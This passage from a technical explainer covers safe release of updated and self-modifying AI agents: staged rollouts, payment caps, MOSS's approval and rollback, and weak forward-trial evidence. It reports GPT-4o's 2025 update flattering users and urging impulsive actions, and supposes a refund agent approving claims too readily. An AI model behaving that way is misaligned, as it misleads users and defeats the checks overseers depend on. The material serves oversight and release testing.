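A small release gives customers little chance to learn the new refund rule. If the operator randomly assigns 1% of sessions to the candidate, someone who tries a dishonest claim has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the new rule. Assigning customers instead of sessions lets the same people encounter the rule repeatedly, but advice about exploiting it will still spread slowly while that advice works for so few people.

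The operator can widen the release to 5%, 25% and then all customers, waiting at each stage long enough for customers to change their behaviour. In the earlier example, the candidate's gain disappeared once new fraudulent claims reached 12.5% of requests. The operator might therefore stop widening the release and investigate if these claims reach 8% of requests.

### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

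Rollback restores the incumbent, but it doesn't recover money the candidate has paid out. Monitoring alone is a poor safeguard against such harm because it detects a payment only after the candidate has made it.

Restrictions set in advance limit the damage a candidate can do. If software caps its total payments at $500 a day, a 30-day release can't pay out more than $15,000. Holding each payment for a day lets staff cancel it if they stop the release. Gupta and colleagues design tools so that repeating a call has no further effect, because a language model may retry after an unclear response. A refund tool built this way would not pay the same claim twice. For agents that can change records or trigger outside processes, Lonkar suggests that an unseen run or human approval may be more appropriate than live use.

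Restrictions are also needed for harms that are discovered late. Suppose the operator discovers fraud only after 60 days, when a stock count shows that goods were never returned. A 30-day release would end with no recorded fraud even if fraud were common. The operator can't use all 3,000 sessions to judge fraud until 60 days after the last one, so it should keep the payment cap until then.

### Three later sessions as evidence

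*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* gives an example of weak evidence from use. When the harness can't replay a failure, it runs a forward trial, applying the new rule live in the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. The trial has no protected cases, so it can't show whether the rule has broken something else.

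If the harness has no earlier record, it assumes that the failure occurred in every previous session. A rule then passes if at least one of the three sessions is free of the failure. If the failure really affects half of all sessions and the rule does nothing, the chance that the rule passes is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If the harness had the true earlier rate, the useless rule would pass 50% of the time, which is still far too often. The command-line tasks relied entirely on forward trials, which may help explain why the harness rejected no rules there.

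### User approval and rollback in MOSS

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds release controls into a system that rewrites an agent's source code. The paper applies the system to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack. MOSS collects parts of real sessions where the agent did badly, and a separate coding agent writes a fix. The candidate then attempts the same tasks several times in isolated containers, without access to the user's stored data. If the candidate passes MOSS's evaluation, the system notifies the user, who can inspect the plan, code changes and scores. The system applies the change only after the user approves it.

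MOSS then replaces the running program and checks every five seconds, for up to 90 seconds, that the new version is running and responding. If three checks in a row succeed, MOSS makes the change permanent, which can happen within about 15 seconds. Otherwise, it restores the last version known to work. These checks can catch a program that crashes, but they would miss bad decisions by an agent that keeps running, such as approving every refund.

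Cai and colleagues decided against a small release because each installation is a single program tied to its stored sessions, memory and credentials. The old and new versions use the same stored data, so restoring the old program doesn't remove false entries the new one saved. Lonkar notes that rolling back a change to memory may also require restoring a snapshot.

In MOSS's published test, the average score on four auditing tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round, but the same four tasks were used to develop the fix and to measure the gain. The four were two tasks, each in Chinese and English, and one of these versions produced nearly half of the total gain. Approval was also automatic, so the test doesn't show whether users can judge a proposed change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, which has the same first author as the MOSS paper, acknowledges that even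 with approval and rollback, an adopted version may do worse on tasks that earlier versions completed successfully.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that had passed a trial with real users and then had to be withdrawn. Developers made this update, so it illustrates release testing and is no instance of self-modification. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had the following evidence before release:

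| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, but no release test specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off; some worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. It began the full release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

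A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, all of which may favour a flattering model. The update had also added those ratings as a training signal, so the trial partly measured what the training had optimised. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions change over time. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together.

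After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, to give expert testing more weight, and in some cases to add a trial with volunteers. Similarly, staff could halt a release of the refund agent if the candidate seems to approve refunds too readily, and write a test for that problem before expanding the release.

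### Updating the tests for the next change

The new version's logs can improve the simulator. They contain immediate payments, which the old logs lacked, so the operator can check whether simulated customers behave like real ones after receiving one. The operator should also record each change's predicted and actual gains, including for changes that were rolled back, because the rolled-back changes show which bad changes the simulator passes. If the simulator predicted a gain of 9 points and real use produced 6, comparing the gains by type of request can help locate the error.

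Keeping a few customers on the old version helps measure the new version's gain in deployment. But dishonest customers attracted by the new rule may send claims to both versions, so the operator also needs the old version's record from before the release.

The task mix needs updating too. If fraudulent claims have grown to 5% of requests, the next simulated test should include them at that rate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring the pattern of tool calls and repeating the tests when it shifts. The operator can randomly assign new sessions either to the agent, as material for its next proposal, or to the sealed audit.

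*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* also requires fresh reference data after each adoption, because its rule measures gains and losses against the version now in use. The refund agent's failure rate has fallen from 30% to 24%, and many small claims it used to fail can now serve as protected cases.

The reference version, a fixed older version of the agent that guards against gradual decline, should change less often. When the operator replaces it, Lonkar requires a direct test of the new reference against the old one. The permitted losses add up, so the operator should also limit the total. Suppose the operator replaces the reference three times, allowing a loss of 1 point each time, and lets the current agent fall 2 points below the latest reference. The agent could then end up 5 points below the original reference without breaking any single limit.
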